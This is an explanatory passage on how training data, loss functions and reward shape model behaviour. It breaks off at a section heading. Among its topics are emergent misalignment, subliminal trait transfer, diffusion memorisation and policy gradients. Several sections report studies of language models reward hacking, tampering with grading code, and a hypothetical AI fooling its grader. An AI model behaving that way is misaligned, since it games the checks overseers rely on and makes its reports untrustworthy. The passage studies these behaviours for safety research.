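The best-known evidence that small features of a dataset can change a model's general behaviour comes from *fine-tuning*, in which engineers train a finished model further on a smaller dataset. As *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned chat models on programming conversations in which the assistant's code contained security holes. The models then wrote insecure code, as expected, but they also gave toxic and otherwise harmful responses to prompts unrelated to programming. Betley and colleagues called this *emergent misalignment*. It did not appear when the code was secure, or when the code was insecure but framed as educational.

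Two datasets can contain the same insecure code as answers and differ only in the requests that precede it. The loss function is the same for both, and the model learns to write the same code. Yet training makes the model worse in general when the code is written for a customer's program, but not when it is requested for a security class. A plausible explanation is that the request changes what the answer implies about its author. Someone who slips a security hole into a customer's program is careless or malicious, while someone who writes the same code for a security class is being helpful. Training on the first kind of conversation could strengthen whatever the model has learned about malicious authors in general.

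This supports Betker's emphasis on data, since nobody could have predicted the difference from the loss function or the architecture. But the same dataset affected some models more than others, with the strongest effect in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model for programming. The effect of the fine-tuning data also depended on what the models had learned in earlier training.

### Same data, different starting points

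The cleanest test of the convergence claim is to repeat a training run and change only the random seed. In Mayilvahanan and colleagues' experiment, the average losses of such runs fell on the same curve. But averages can hide disagreement about individual inputs, as they would for Byrd and Lipton's cat-and-dog classifiers with different random starts.

*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) connects this to *underspecification*, where the training data don't single out one solution. A convergence result for one set of test questions doesn't rule out underspecification, because two solutions that give the same answers on that set may differ elsewhere.

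In *subliminal learning*, a model picks up a trait from another model's output, even though the output doesn't mention the trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the original experiment, which Alex Cloud and colleagues ran in 2025. They told one language model, the teacher, that it was obsessed with cats, then had it continue lists of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They fine-tuned a second model, the student, on only these numbers. The student sometimes became obsessed with cats too, and might answer a question about its favourite animal with cat puns. A person reading the dataset would have seen nothing wrong with it.

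*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) summarises Cloud and colleagues' explanation of subliminal learning, which depends on the teacher and student having the same starting parameters. They proved that, under suitable conditions, training such a student on the teacher's outputs moves its parameters towards the teacher's, whatever the outputs are about. They did not find the effect when the two models had independent starting parameters.

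A toy teacher model with two parameters, u and v, shows how this can happen. It outputs u when asked for a number, and u × v when asked how much it likes cats, where 0 means indifference. The teacher starts at u = 0 and v = 1, so both answers are 0. An engineer then trains it by gradient descent, in very small steps, until its answer to the cat question is 1. Training moves the parameters to about u = 0.79 and v = 1.27, so the answer to the number question rises to about 0.79 as a side effect.

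A student then trains on that number alone. The number question involves only u, so u rises to 0.79 and v does not change.

| Student's starting parameters | Loss on the number after training | Liking for cats before | Liking for cats after |
|---|---|---|---|
| u = 0, v = 1 (same as the teacher) | 0 | 0 | 0.79 |
| u = 0, v = −1 | 0 | 0 | −0.79 |

Both students compute the same answers before training and fit the training data perfectly after it, but one comes to like cats and the other to dislike them. Nothing in the data or the loss distinguishes the two students. The number carries information about the teacher's preference only for a student that connects u to the preference in the same way the teacher does.

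More recent experiments complicate this account. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* finds that a preference can pass between language models that differ in starting parameters, data order, training text, size and architecture. These experiments used base models, which have been trained to predict text but not yet to act as chat assistants. The preference may pass because training on human text gives different networks similar internal connections, so the student resembles the teacher despite having different starting parameters. That would fit a mild version of the Platonic hypothesis. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) finds that a student often acquires a trait related to the teacher's instead of the same one, and that the traits form clusters.

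The title *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* suggests another cause. LoRA is a fine-tuning method that keeps the original parameters fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. If the effect depends on LoRA, then whether the same numbers and the same loss pass on a preference depends on which parameters the engineer allows to change. This would be further evidence against the convergence claim, though of a different kind from dependence on a shared starting point.

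How much subliminal learning counts against Betker depends on what "the dataset" includes. The student's starting point in fine-tuning is mostly a product of the text it trained on before, so if that text counts as part of the dataset, the student's susceptibility to the numbers may also come from data. The lists of numbers clearly don't determine the result by themselves, because a network starting from random parameters would have no concept of a cat. Testing the convergence claim requires comparing models with the same complete history of data and different random starts. Cloud and colleagues' failed transfers between independently initialised models come closest to this, though the newer results suggest that such failures are not universal.

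### Crediting behaviour to particular examples

If a model's behaviour comes from its data, it should be possible to work out which examples are responsible for a given output. Researchers call this *data attribution*. The most direct method is to remove an example, train again and see what changes. For a large language model, this would require a full training run for every example, so researchers have to estimate the effect instead. The formula for how each example changes the function provides one way to attribute an output to the examples used in a single run.

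Even the exact effect of a training example depends on more than the data. In the two-weight model from the previous section, training on the single example raised the prediction on a new input by 1 from one set of starting weights and by only 0.4 from another.

Repeated examples also make it hard to measure influence by removing one example at a time. If the dataset contains the same example twice, removing either copy changes nothing, because gradient descent still reaches the same perfect fit with the other. Each copy would get a score of zero, although together they produce the entire change in the prediction. Web text contains many near-copies, so a low score for a document doesn't show that its content had no influence. Someone who wants to remove a behaviour by deleting its sources has to find whole groups of examples that have the same effect.

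### From data to internal structure

*You Are What You Eat*, a position paper by Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues, makes the most developed argument for treating the data as central to AI safety. It starts from the observation that most methods for making a language model behave well work by changing what it trains on. Engineers fine-tune the model on good answers, on comparisons in which people prefer one answer to another, or on answers that a model has revised to follow written principles. These methods change the data distribution, which changes the training objective and therefore where gradient descent leads. None of them writes a rule into the network, which instead develops internal machinery in response to the training, and that machinery determines how it behaves in new situations.

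The paper's main worry is that the data could describe the desired behaviour perfectly and training could still produce something else. It illustrates this with a result from *singular learning theory*, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models like neural networks. The theory concerns Bayesian learning, in which every setting of the parameters has a probability that the data then update. Suppose that one region of the parameter space contains a complicated solution with the lowest loss, and another contains a simpler solution whose loss is higher by d per example. Each solution has a measure of complexity, which is lower when a larger volume of nearby parameters works almost as well. If the simpler one is lower by c on this measure, then after n examples the logarithm of the odds in its favour is approximately

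c · log n − d · n

The advantage of accuracy grows in proportion to n, while the advantage of simplicity grows slowly. With c = 10 and d = 0.01, for example, the simpler solution is more probable up to about 9,100 examples. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues imagine a case where the complicated solution is the behaviour the designers want, with all its exceptions and fine distinctions, and the simple one is a shortcut that works on most of the training cases.

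This is an analogy, because neural networks learn by gradient descent, not Bayesian updating. The paper supports it with one experiment, in which small transformers learned to solve regression problems from examples in their input. During training, they moved first towards a simple solution and later to a more complex one, much as the Bayesian calculation would suggest as the number of examples grows. But the simple solution generalised, while the complex one relied on memorised problems. A preference for simplicity can therefore favour the behaviour designers want as well as the shortcut.

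Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues consider two objections. The first is that engineers have built today's models without much theory, so they can continue to find out by trial and error which data work. In reply, Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues point out that people also built steam engines by tinkering, until higher pressures led to fatal accidents and made a theory of heat necessary. The second objection is that large networks may be too complicated for anyone to understand how their data shape their behaviour. They answer that researchers have already found interpretable structure inside large language models, but concede that the level of understanding needed for safety may be out of reach.

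Emergent misalignment strengthens the case against relying on trial and error. A team that tested its fine-tuned model only on programming would have found insecure code and missed the wider change in its behaviour. Other research that the paper cites found that further fine-tuning can easily undo a model's safety training, which suggests that data can change behaviour without removing the mechanisms that produced the old behaviour. Reinforcement learning complicates this further because the model's actions affect what data it receives.

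Despite its title, the paper is evidence against the claim that the dataset fully determines the trained model. Its argument depends on two models being able to fit the same data and generalise differently, and it uses the inductive bias of training to explain which one an engineer gets.

### Which claim the evidence supports

The evidence favours the comparative claim, within limits. Among language models of broadly similar design and with standard training, changing the text can affect average test losses far more than changing the architecture, optimiser or seed. But some changes of text, such as switching between C4 and the Pile, matter less than a change of architecture. The insecure-code experiments also show that data can greatly affect behaviour outside the subject of the training examples, but they do not compare that effect with the effect of other choices.

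Nobody has established the convergence claim. Representations agree in part, and how much they agree depends on how researchers measure it. Networks trained on the same data with different seeds still disagree about individual inputs, and larger models might reduce that disagreement without eliminating it. The data are therefore the first place to look when predicting how a language model will usually respond. They are a less reliable guide to behaviour that is rare or appears only in unfamiliar situations, where two models with the same average loss can differ most.

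## Loss and data as an environment, the learned function as a policy

One long reply to Davis's *A Surprising Development in the Study of Multi-layer Parameterized Graphical Function Approximators* treats the loss function and the training data together as an *environment*, which sets problems and scores the answers. The learned function is a *policy*, a rule that gives an action for every situation. Gradient descent selects a policy that does well in this environment. The commenter concluded that a function with the lowest possible loss is an optimal policy. According to the commenter, this policy's utility function is the loss with the data filled in and the sign reversed, because high utility is good and high loss is bad. On this view, Davis and Yudkowsky were both wrong.

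### A decision problem with one step

In each round, the environment draws an example (x, y) at random from the dataset. The policy f receives x, without y, and returns f(x). The payoff is −ℓ(f(x), y), and the round ends. The expected payoff is therefore

E[−ℓ(f(x), y)] = −(1/N) · Σ ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ) = −L(θ)

so the parameters with the highest expected payoff are the ones with the lowest training objective. Drawing the examples from the wider source instead of the dataset gives the population objective in the same way. The policy's output has no effect on which example comes next, whereas in reinforcement learning it usually does.

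The workshop needed 0, 0, 0 and 10 spare parts on four similar days. Under squared error, the policy that always outputs 2.5 has an expected payoff of −18.75, the highest of any single output. A slip of paper with "2.5" written on it could implement this policy, even though someone watching could describe it as an agent that knows how often each demand occurs and dislikes squared errors.

A policy is optimal only relative to a family of functions, as well as to a loss and data, a point the argument leaves implicit. For example, the best straight line for the points (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 5) is y = 2.5x − 0.5. Its expected payoff is −0.5, the highest that any straight line can get, but it misses all three answers. At x = 0, it outputs −0.5 when 0 would have a higher payoff. An observer who assumed that every output was the best one available would conclude that the correct answers were −0.5,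 2 and 4.5.

### Representation theorems

When decision theorists say that someone has a utility function, they usually mean something about the person's choices. A *representation theorem* makes this precise. The best known, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, concerns an agent's preferences among gambles. If the agent can compare any two gambles, its preferences do not run in a circle, and they stay consistent in certain ways when gambles are mixed, then each outcome can be assigned a number so that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected number. The agent chooses as if it calculated expected utility, whether or not it does.

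An agent's preferences must meet substantial requirements before a utility function can represent them. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* describes agents that have preferences among short courses of events and among long ones, but none between a short one and a long one. No utility function can represent such an agent. If it prefers one short course to another and has no preference between either of them and a certain long course, the function would have to assign the long course the same number as both short ones. But the short ones must have different numbers, because the agent prefers one to the other.

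The commenter applies the behavioural standard to both Davis and Yudkowsky. Davis had asked what it would mean for a fitted line to represent squared error. The commenter answers that the line can be optimal with respect to squared error on its data, although nothing in the line stands for squared error. Yudkowsky had denied that training on an exact loss function makes an AI represent that loss. But a function that minimises the loss automatically represents the training objective in this behavioural sense, so his denial holds at best for functions whose loss is very low but not minimal.

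The commenter then softened the charge against Yudkowsky, because he had written about an *explicit internal* representation, which even a function at the exact minimum need not contain. The commenter still found the passage careless because it suggests that designers want a model with the loss inside it. The commenter thought such a model probably wouldn't do anything catastrophic, since it would plan only for the world of its training data. But people want systems that respond sensibly to new problems, and the loss on old data doesn't describe how to do that.

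The argument does not really need a representation theorem, which derives a utility function from choices. Here the loss and the data come first, and their minimiser is optimal for them by definition. The conclusion is therefore hard to deny, but it tells us little new about the function.

This framing does answer Turner's objection that treating reward as the thing an agent values is a type error. The commenter thought this objection went too far when applied to a loss. A loss function takes an output and a correct answer and returns a number for training to reduce, so it makes sense to ask how close a trained function comes to the lowest possible average loss. Whether the function has goals is a separate question, and another participant in the thread suspected that Turner would object to assuming that training produces systems with goals at all.

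### Working back from behaviour to the loss

Many losses can share a minimiser, so a model's choices rarely identify its loss. If the loss were the model's utility function in the full sense of the theorem, the choices should identify it, apart from the choice of zero and unit. Suppose an observer knows the workshop's records and sees the policy output 2.5. The observer can rule out absolute error, since its best prediction is 0. Squared error fits, but so does every other Bregman loss, including the one built from φ(y) = y⁴.

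Restricting the choice of outputs would separate these two losses. If the only outputs allowed were 0 and 4, squared error would be lower for 4, averaging 21 against 25 for 0. The loss built from y⁴ would be lower for 0, averaging 2,500 against 2,628 for 4. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem can pin down a utility function because it assumes preferences over every such pair. A trained predictor gives only one output for each input, which doesn't show how the other outputs would rank against each other.

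If any utility function is allowed, every policy is optimal for at least one, such as the function that assigns 1 to doing what the policy does and 0 to anything else. Calling a system a utility maximiser therefore predicts nothing by itself. People who find the idea useful also assume simplicity. Assuming a simple utility function and simple beliefs leads to different predictions in a new situation than assuming a simple policy. But the assumption that the utility function and beliefs are simple needs its own evidence, which the training examples can't provide if both descriptions fit them equally well.

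### Low loss and the lowest loss

The commenter's conclusion depends on reaching the minimum, and large models don't reach it. A weaker version still holds for them. Suppose that some function in the family gives the best possible prediction at every input, and define a model's *excess* at an input as its loss there minus that function's loss. The excess is never negative, so if its average over the inputs the environment draws is ε, it can exceed δ on at most a fraction ε/δ of draws. For example, if the average excess is 0.01, the excess can be greater than 1 on at most 1% of draws.

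This bound is much weaker for rare inputs. If one input turns up once in a million draws, an excess of 1,000 on it adds only 0.001 to the average. The output at an input that the environment never draws does not affect the payoff, so the cubic curves through the three points are all optimal policies even though they disagree at x = 3. If a policy is near-optimal, we can conclude only that it usually does well on the kinds of problem it trained on.

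Turner even doubts that training is well described as minimising loss. He was replying to Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, in a discussion of whether training could produce a model that behaves well only to protect other aims. Turner objects to the common practice of describing two algorithms in English, judging informally that the second would get a lower loss, and inferring that gradient descent will favour it.

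One piece of his evidence is that engineers often stop training early to make good use of their computing budget. Another is *distillation*, in which a small network learns to copy the output probabilities of a larger one. The small network can reach a substantially lower loss this way than if it is trained directly on the data until it stops improving, which means that direct training missed a better function in the same family. This is good evidence against equating the trained model with the minimiser. It doesn't show that loss is a poor guide to which functions training will reject, because neither procedure would keep a function with a very high loss on the data.

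Hubinger answered that training selects models based on some combination of loss and inductive bias. Since nobody knows the exact trade-off, he would start from the loss a powerful future model is likely to reach and ask which functions with that loss the inductive biases favour. Turner said nobody knows that training makes such a trade-off. He preferred to describe training as a series of updates that each reduce the loss locally. Both accepted that a model can do well in training without thinking about training. Hubinger expected strong pressure for the model to perform well, but no such pressure for it to try internally to perform well.

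### Image generators that miss the minimum

Diffusion models are a good test of these distinctions because the exact minimiser of their training objective has a known formula. In each round of training, the environment draws a picture from the dataset, shrinks its pixel values by a factor α, and adds random noise of size σ to every pixel. The network receives the noisy picture z and the noise level, and estimates the noise. This amounts to estimating the clean picture, since either one gives the other by subtraction. The loss is squared error, so the best estimate is a mean, here the average of all the training pictures that z might have come from:

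D(z) = Σ wᵢxᵢ, with wᵢ proportional to exp(−‖z − αxᵢ‖²/2σ²)

The weight wᵢ is the probability that xᵢ was the original picture. Suppose the training data consists of two single-pixel pictures, one black (−1) and one white (1), and there is no shrinking. If z is 0.5, the best estimate is 0.46 when σ is 1, 0.96 when σ is 0.5, and within a millionth of 1 when σ is 0.25.

To make a new picture, the engineer starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly, removing a little noise each time. With the exact minimiser, this process ends at a training picture. As the noise level falls, the nearest training picture gets almost all the weight and the estimate moves towards it, which increases its weight further.

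Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, attribute the gap between real diffusion models and this minimiser to two properties of convolutional networks. These networks calculate each output pixel from a limited neighbourhood of the input, and they treat a patch in much the same way wherever it occurs. Kamb and Ganguli derived the function with the lowest squared error among functions that have both properties. It compares the patch around each pixel with every patch in every training picture, so different parts of the output can come from different training patches. If the training set is one all-black and one all-white picture, the unrestricted minimiser can generate only those two pictures. With neighbourhoods of 3 × 3 pixels, the restricted minimiser can generate any black-and-white pattern in which each pixel has the majority colour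 of the 3 × 3 patch around it. The number of such patterns grows exponentially with the size of the picture.

Kamb and Ganguli then gave their formula and trained networks the same starting noise and compared the resulting pictures one by one. Across two kinds of convolutional network and four collections of small images, the median r², which is 1 for a perfect match, was between 0.89 and 0.96. The abstract gives slightly higher figures for two of the collections than the detailed results do. The formula also reproduces some of the networks' characteristic mistakes, such as trousers with three legs. Late in the process the neighbourhoods are less than about five pixels wide, so one part of the picture develops into a leg without any information about how many legs are elsewhere.

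Kamb and Ganguli measured the size of the neighbourhoods in the trained networks and adjusted it at each noise level, so the formula isn't a pure prediction. For the faces, the formula also matched one of the two architectures better when each patch could draw only on the same location in the training pictures. Still, this is an unusually successful case of working out a network's outputs from the loss, the data and a few facts about the architecture. The network is close to optimal within a restricted family, like the best line through three points.

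The architecture doesn't fully explain the restriction, because one of the networks could in principle use the whole picture but behaved as if it couldn't on three of the four collections. The match is weaker for networks with *attention* layers, which can connect distant parts of a picture. Over 100 pictures from such a network trained on CIFAR-10, the median r² was 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the unrestricted minimiser. The patches still explain much of the result, but the network often combines them into a more coherent object than the formula does.

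### When to stop

A network that can memorise its training pictures can still make new ones if training stops before it memorises them. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) trained a network with four million parameters on sets of 128 to 32,768 greyscale photographs of faces, each 32 × 32 pixels. At intervals during training, they generated 10,000 pictures and counted the copies. A picture counted as a copy if its distance to the nearest training photograph was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest.

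The pictures became good after about 100,000 steps, whatever the number of training photographs. Copies of those photographs appeared after about 300 steps for each photograph in the set. With 1,000 photographs, an engineer could stop training anywhere between 100,000 and 300,000 steps and get good new faces. With 10,000, the upper limit would be 3 million steps. By the same arithmetic, with fewer than about 330 photographs, copies would appear before the pictures became good. With 32,768 photographs, the loss on new photographs stayed close to the training loss even after 11 million steps, perhaps because that many photographs were close to the limit of what the network could memorise.

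Bonnaire and colleagues also ran training in which every step used the whole dataset, so the network processed each photograph equally often whatever the dataset's size. Larger datasets still delayed the copying, so how often the network processes each photograph does not fully explain the delay. They explain the delay by dividing the exact minimiser into a smooth part, which is close to the minimiser of the population objective, and a jagged part that depends on the particular photographs. Networks learn smooth patterns first, and the jagged part takes longer to learn as the dataset grows. They derived the same two timescales mathematically for a simplified network that trains only its last layer.

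So the best description of the model can change while the loss, the data and the architecture stay the same. Between the two times, the model is closer to the minimiser of the population objective than to the minimiser of the training objective, although every step followed the slope of the training objective. If training continues, the model moves towards the training minimiser and starts to reproduce its training photographs. The exact step counts apply to small networks trained by stochastic gradient descent with *momentum*, which carries part of each step into the next. In a test on artificial data with Adam, which most engineers use for diffusion models, both times came much sooner.

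### Optimal on the inputs that training covers

Song, Kim and colleagues (2025) argue in *Selective Underfitting in Diffusion Models* that whether a diffusion model falls short of the minimiser before that second stage depends on which inputs are examined. Random noise can take any value, so the training environment covers every possible input in principle, but in practice it covers very little of the space. For a picture with 1,024 pixel values, the total length of the added noise is almost always between 30 and 34 times σ, so the noisy versions of a training picture lie in a thin shell around it. At most noise levels the shells of different pictures do not overlap, and the correct answer inside a shell is the picture at its centre.

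Song and colleagues compared networks of four sizes, trained on the ImageNet photograph collection, with the exact minimiser. Larger networks were closer to the minimiser inside the shells but further from it on the inputs that arise while generating a picture. Generation starts from pure noise and leaves the shells after a few steps, so for most of the process the network works on inputs of a kind it almost never received in training.

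In another test, Song and colleagues added noise to training photographs and had the largest network remove it. The network returned the original photograph at every noise level up to about 80% of the way to pure noise. This is much better evidence of memorisation at high noise levels than at low ones, where any good denoiser would recover even a photograph it had never processed. The result is hard to reconcile with those from the smaller networks of Bonnaire and colleagues. Their losses on training and new photographs were nearly identical until late in training, which suggests that they did not match the minimiser even on their training inputs. The difference may come from the size of the networks or the length of training.

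If Song and colleagues are right, the image generator is nearly optimal in its training environment and also makes pictures that the optimal policy would never make. The bound on the average excess allows both, because inputs outside the shells carry almost no weight in the training objective. Song and colleagues also report that enlarging the region covered in training makes a model worse at producing new pictures. So part of what users value in the generator, its ability to produce new pictures, depends on how it handles inputs that its training objective barely constrained.

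### Three senses of "optimises"

"The model optimises X" can mean three things. Training may have *selected* the model for X, so that the updates that produced it tended to lower a loss or raise a score. The model may *behave optimally* for X on the training distribution, at least within some family of functions. Or it may *compute* X, or an estimate of it, and search for outputs that score well. The examples show that a model can optimise X in one of these senses but not another. In the table, X is low average loss on each system's own training data.

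| System | Training selected it for X | It behaves optimally for X | It computes X and searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line fitted to three points by gradient descent | Yes | Among straight lines | No |
| Table of the three answers, copied by hand | No | Yes | No |
| Diffusion model that makes new pictures | Yes | Nearly, if Song and colleagues are right | Nothing in these experiments suggests it |
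| Imaginary network that scores possible outputs against stored answers and returns the best | If training produced it | Yes, if the search is thorough | Yes |

Evidence for the first sense comes from the history of the training run. Evidence for the second requires the model's outputs and a benchmark for the best possible score, which diffusion models have and language models mostly lack. Only the third is a claim about the model's internal machinery, so supporting it requires examining that machinery, or at least finding behaviour that a system without a search would be unlikely to produce. In item 16, Yudkowsky denies that the third follows from training, and Davis's line is an example where the third does not hold. The reply about environments and policies establishes the second if, as it assumes, training reaches the minimum.

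Even the third sense leaves X incomplete. If the imaginary network stores only the answers for x = 0, 1 and 2, it has no stored answer to score an output against at x = 3, so every output is equally good. To choose one, it would need an estimate of the correct answer at x = 3, which neither squared error nor the three points supply.

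## Reward, where the policy produces its own training data

In *reinforcement learning*, a policy produces its own training data. The policy acts, the environment returns a *reward* (a number meant to be higher when the policy has done better), and the recorded actions and rewards become the data for the next update. Nobody supplies a correct answer, unlike in supervised learning. In course slides from UT Austin, the code for supervised learning loops over a dataset that exists before the loop starts, while the code for reinforcement learning collects its dataset inside the loop. Companies now train language models this way after the models have learned to predict text, for example by rewarding a model when its program passes a set of tests.

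The dataset D depends on the parameters θ, so engineers can't fill in the data once and get a fixed function of θ.

### From reward to an update

In the simplest case, the policy makes one decision per *episode*, or attempt at the task. It takes action a with probability π_θ(a) and receives reward R(a). Training should raise the expected reward, J(θ) = Σ π_θ(a) · R(a).

The gradient of J, its list of derivatives, is Σ R(a) · ∇π_θ(a). Computing this sum directly would require the reward for every action, including those the policy has never taken. But ∇log π equals ∇π/π, so ∇π can be replaced by π · ∇log π, which gives

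∇J(θ) = Σ π_θ(a) · R(a) · ∇log π_θ(a) = E[R(a) · ∇log π_θ(a)], with a drawn from π_θ

This is an average over the policy's own actions, so engineers can estimate it by letting the policy act and recording what happens. The basic *policy-gradient* update takes one action and changes the parameters by

h · R(a) · ∇log π_θ(a)

where h is the step size. A positive reward makes the action more probable, and a larger reward does so more strongly.

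OpenAI's *Intro to Policy Optimization*, part of its Spinning Up documentation, derives the version for episodes with many steps. The log-probability of an episode is a sum of terms, some for the policy's actions and some for the environment's responses. The environment's terms don't contain θ, so their derivatives are zero and the gradient can be computed without a formula for the environment. R becomes the total reward for the episode, or just the reward that came after the action, since an action can't affect earlier rewards.

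Neural network software expects a loss to reduce, so engineers write one whose gradient is this estimate with the sign reversed. Apart from an adjustment to the rewards, the loss in Stanford's *Policy Gradients* is

L(θ) = −(1/N) · Σ R(aₙ) · log π_θ(aₙ)

This is the log loss used for language models, except that the policy's own actions replace the correct answers and the rewards serve as weights.

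OpenAI warns that this is not a loss function in the usual sense, because its data depend on the parameters and it doesn't measure performance. Suppose action A gives a reward of 1, action B gives 10, and the policy picks each half the time, for an expected reward of 5.5. If the recorded data are a single episode in which it picked A, the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. Raising the probability of A to 0.999 reduces the loss to 0.001, but it also reduces the expected reward to 1.009. The loss gives a valid estimate of the gradient of expected reward only at the parameters that produced the data. After the first step, a lower loss on the same data doesn't guarantee a higher expected reward, so OpenAI tells readers to watch the average reward and ignore the loss.

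### An action the policy never tries

Now suppose the policy initially picks B with probability 0.001, and its single parameter is the log-odds of B. An episode with A changes this parameter by −0.001 times the step size, and an episode with B changes it by +9.99 times the step size. The average change, weighted by how often each occurs, is about +0.009 times the step size, so the expected update correctly favours B.

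A single training run is unlikely to reflect that average. If B's probability never rises above 0.001, the chance that 100 episodes pass without B is at least 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. The data from such a run show only that A gave a reward of 1, recorded 100 times. If B's reward had been −10 or a million instead of 10, the same random draws would have produced the same policy. The same is true of every reward function that gives A a reward of 1, including functions under which that policy is the worst possible.

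Conversely, changing the rewards can affect the run even if the best action stays the same. Subtracting 1 from both rewards keeps B's reward 9 higher than A's and leaves the expected update unchanged. But A's reward is now 0, so episodes with A no longer change the policy. With the original rewards and a step size of 1, B's probability after t episodes of A is about 1/(1000 + t), and the chance of reaching 5,000 episodes without trying B is about 17%. With the reduced rewards, B's probability stays at 0.001 during episodes of A, and the chance is under 1%. Engineers routinely subtract such a *baseline* from rewards, usually to make estimates of the update less noisy.

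The policy does eventually try B in this example, and one try can be enough to make B likely. With a step size of 1 and the original rewards, trying B once at the start would raise its probability from 0.001 to about 0.96. The reward for B therefore has a large effect in some runs and none in others, depending on whether the policy happens to try B.

### Reward as a chisel

Turner drew a general conclusion from this kind of reasoning in the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. He argues that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks, probably won't come to value reward primarily and for its own sake. He also argues that reward strengthens some of the network's computations for selecting actions, rather than measuring how good outcomes are, and that engineers should judge it by the computations it builds.

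Turner's main example is a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever helped the robot recognise and pick up rubbish. The robot may later learn that the button causes these updates, but Turner asks why it would then want to press the button itself. Training has strengthened its tendency to deal with rubbish but has never strengthened plans to get hold of the button, because the robot never had any.

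Theorems guarantee that some learning algorithms reach the policy with the highest reward, provided the agent explores enough. Turner points out that a real agent that tried every available action would soon destroy itself. He compares the robot to a person who has never taken a very rewarding drug. The effect the drug would have on the brain's reward circuitry doesn't draw that person towards it. Likewise, the reward for B doesn't draw the policy towards B in a run where the policy never picks it.

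Turner also considers the argument that training selects for high reward, so it should produce agents that seek reward. He answers that training selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent gets a reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, then training selects for reaching red objects as strongly as for getting reward. So we can't conclude from selection alone that the agent seeks reward, or that it seeks the goal.

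A second essay, *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, applies the idea to safety plans. One common plan is to write an objective that captures what people want and then train an AI to care about exactly that objective. Turner thinks both steps are unnecessary. A dog trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs may first give it a treat for lifting its front paws. The treats help to produce the right behaviour, but they don't represent the trainer's goal, because the trainer doesn't want a dog that lifts its paws as often as possible. Turner compares reward to a chisel for this reason.

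He also thinks the second step would be dangerous if it succeeded. An AI that cares about a grader's estimate of how many diamonds a plan will produce, rather than about diamonds, has a reason to look for plans that fool the grader into giving a higher estimate. Turner would rather train an AI to care about diamonds directly, but he doesn't explain in the essay how to choose rewards that would do this reliably.

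### What the critics get right

The commenter who treated the loss and the data as an environment answered Turner that networks train on a loss built from reward, so a perfectly trained network would be optimal for that loss on its training distribution. This argument works well for a fixed dataset. For policy gradients, the argument has to refer to the expected reward J(θ), because the loss on a batch has a different optimum. If a batch contains 50 episodes with A and 50 with B, the policy that minimises the batch loss picks B with probability 500/550, or about 91%, while the policy with the highest expected reward always picks B.

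Even with that correction, "optimal on the training distribution" is a weaker description here than in supervised learning, because the policy helps determine the distribution. If a policy has only ever picked A, no action in its records did better than A. The commenter also agrees with Turner that we shouldn't assume an agent trained by reinforcement learning adopts its reward as its goal.

Other critics say that Turner's argument covers too few algorithms. The forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target* reports the writer Gwern's view that reward is the target for a broad range of them. Some agents plan ahead using a model of the reward. If the model already includes the fact that B gives a reward of 10, such an agent will pick B in the first episode without having tried it. Davis's imaginary embezzler, which searches for actions with a high estimated bank balance, is an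 agent of this kind. In 2023, Turner added a note limiting his essay to policy-gradient methods without such a model, including PPO. Gwern regards these methods as largely obsolete, which seems too dismissive, since PPO became a standard way to train language models on human feedback.

Language models pose a more serious problem for the argument about the button. The robot had never thought about the button when training began, but a language model has already trained on large amounts of text about reward, tests and AI systems that cheat. It can produce a plan to please its grader at the start of reinforcement learning, and if the plan works, the update will strengthen it. Turner has since accepted this point and considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022. He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't by itself produce a system whose main goal is the reward signal.

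### The same reward with different starting models

If rewards work by strengthening what a model already does, the same reward should have different effects on models with different histories. Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tested this for *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score in a way that violates the intent of the task. For *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, they used a language model to help write two large sets of artificial documents. One set described a fictional world in which Claude, Anthropic's model, often hacks its rewards, and the other described a world in which it never does. Neither set contained demonstrations of hacking.

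Hu and colleagues fine-tuned models on documents about a Claude that reward hacks or on documents about an honest Claude, then gave them tasks meant to elicit cheating. In the model they label XL, the rate of reward hacking was 4.7% without the documents, 9.1% after the documents about hacking, and 3.5% after the documents about honesty. In a version of Claude Haiku, the rates were 4.1%, 7.2% and 2.9%. One of the other models showed no increase after the documents about hacking, and the researchers don't know why.

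They then trained copies of Haiku by reinforcement learning, all with the same reward, which depended only on the format of the answer and not on whether the model cheated. The copies continued to behave differently. In one test, the model could see the code that would grade its program, including a flaw that let the program replace the grading function. The copy with the pro-hacking documents tried to exploit the flaw in 0.09% of cases, compared with 0.02% for the copy without documents and 0.01% for the copy with the anti-hacking documents.

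More realistic training removed most of the worst effects, but some of the milder ones persisted, more often after reinforcement learning than after supervised training. Hu and colleagues think this is because supervised training uses examples from outside the model, whereas in reinforcement learning the model trains on its own output. The experiment was preliminary, and its document sets contained 92 and 150 million tokens, far more text on one subject than a model would normally get.

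Much less data can matter if it contains actual hacks. *Countdown-Code* describes an environment where a model can either solve an arithmetic puzzle or tamper with the program that checks the solution. Models learned to tamper when as little as 1% of the examples in earlier supervised training showed it, and later reinforcement learning made the problem worse. A small share could be enough because reinforcement learning can only amplify a behaviour that the model sometimes produces. In the two-action example, if B's probability starts and stays at 1% instead of 0.1%, the chance of 100 episodes without B falls from 90% to 37%.

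### The same answers with different prompts

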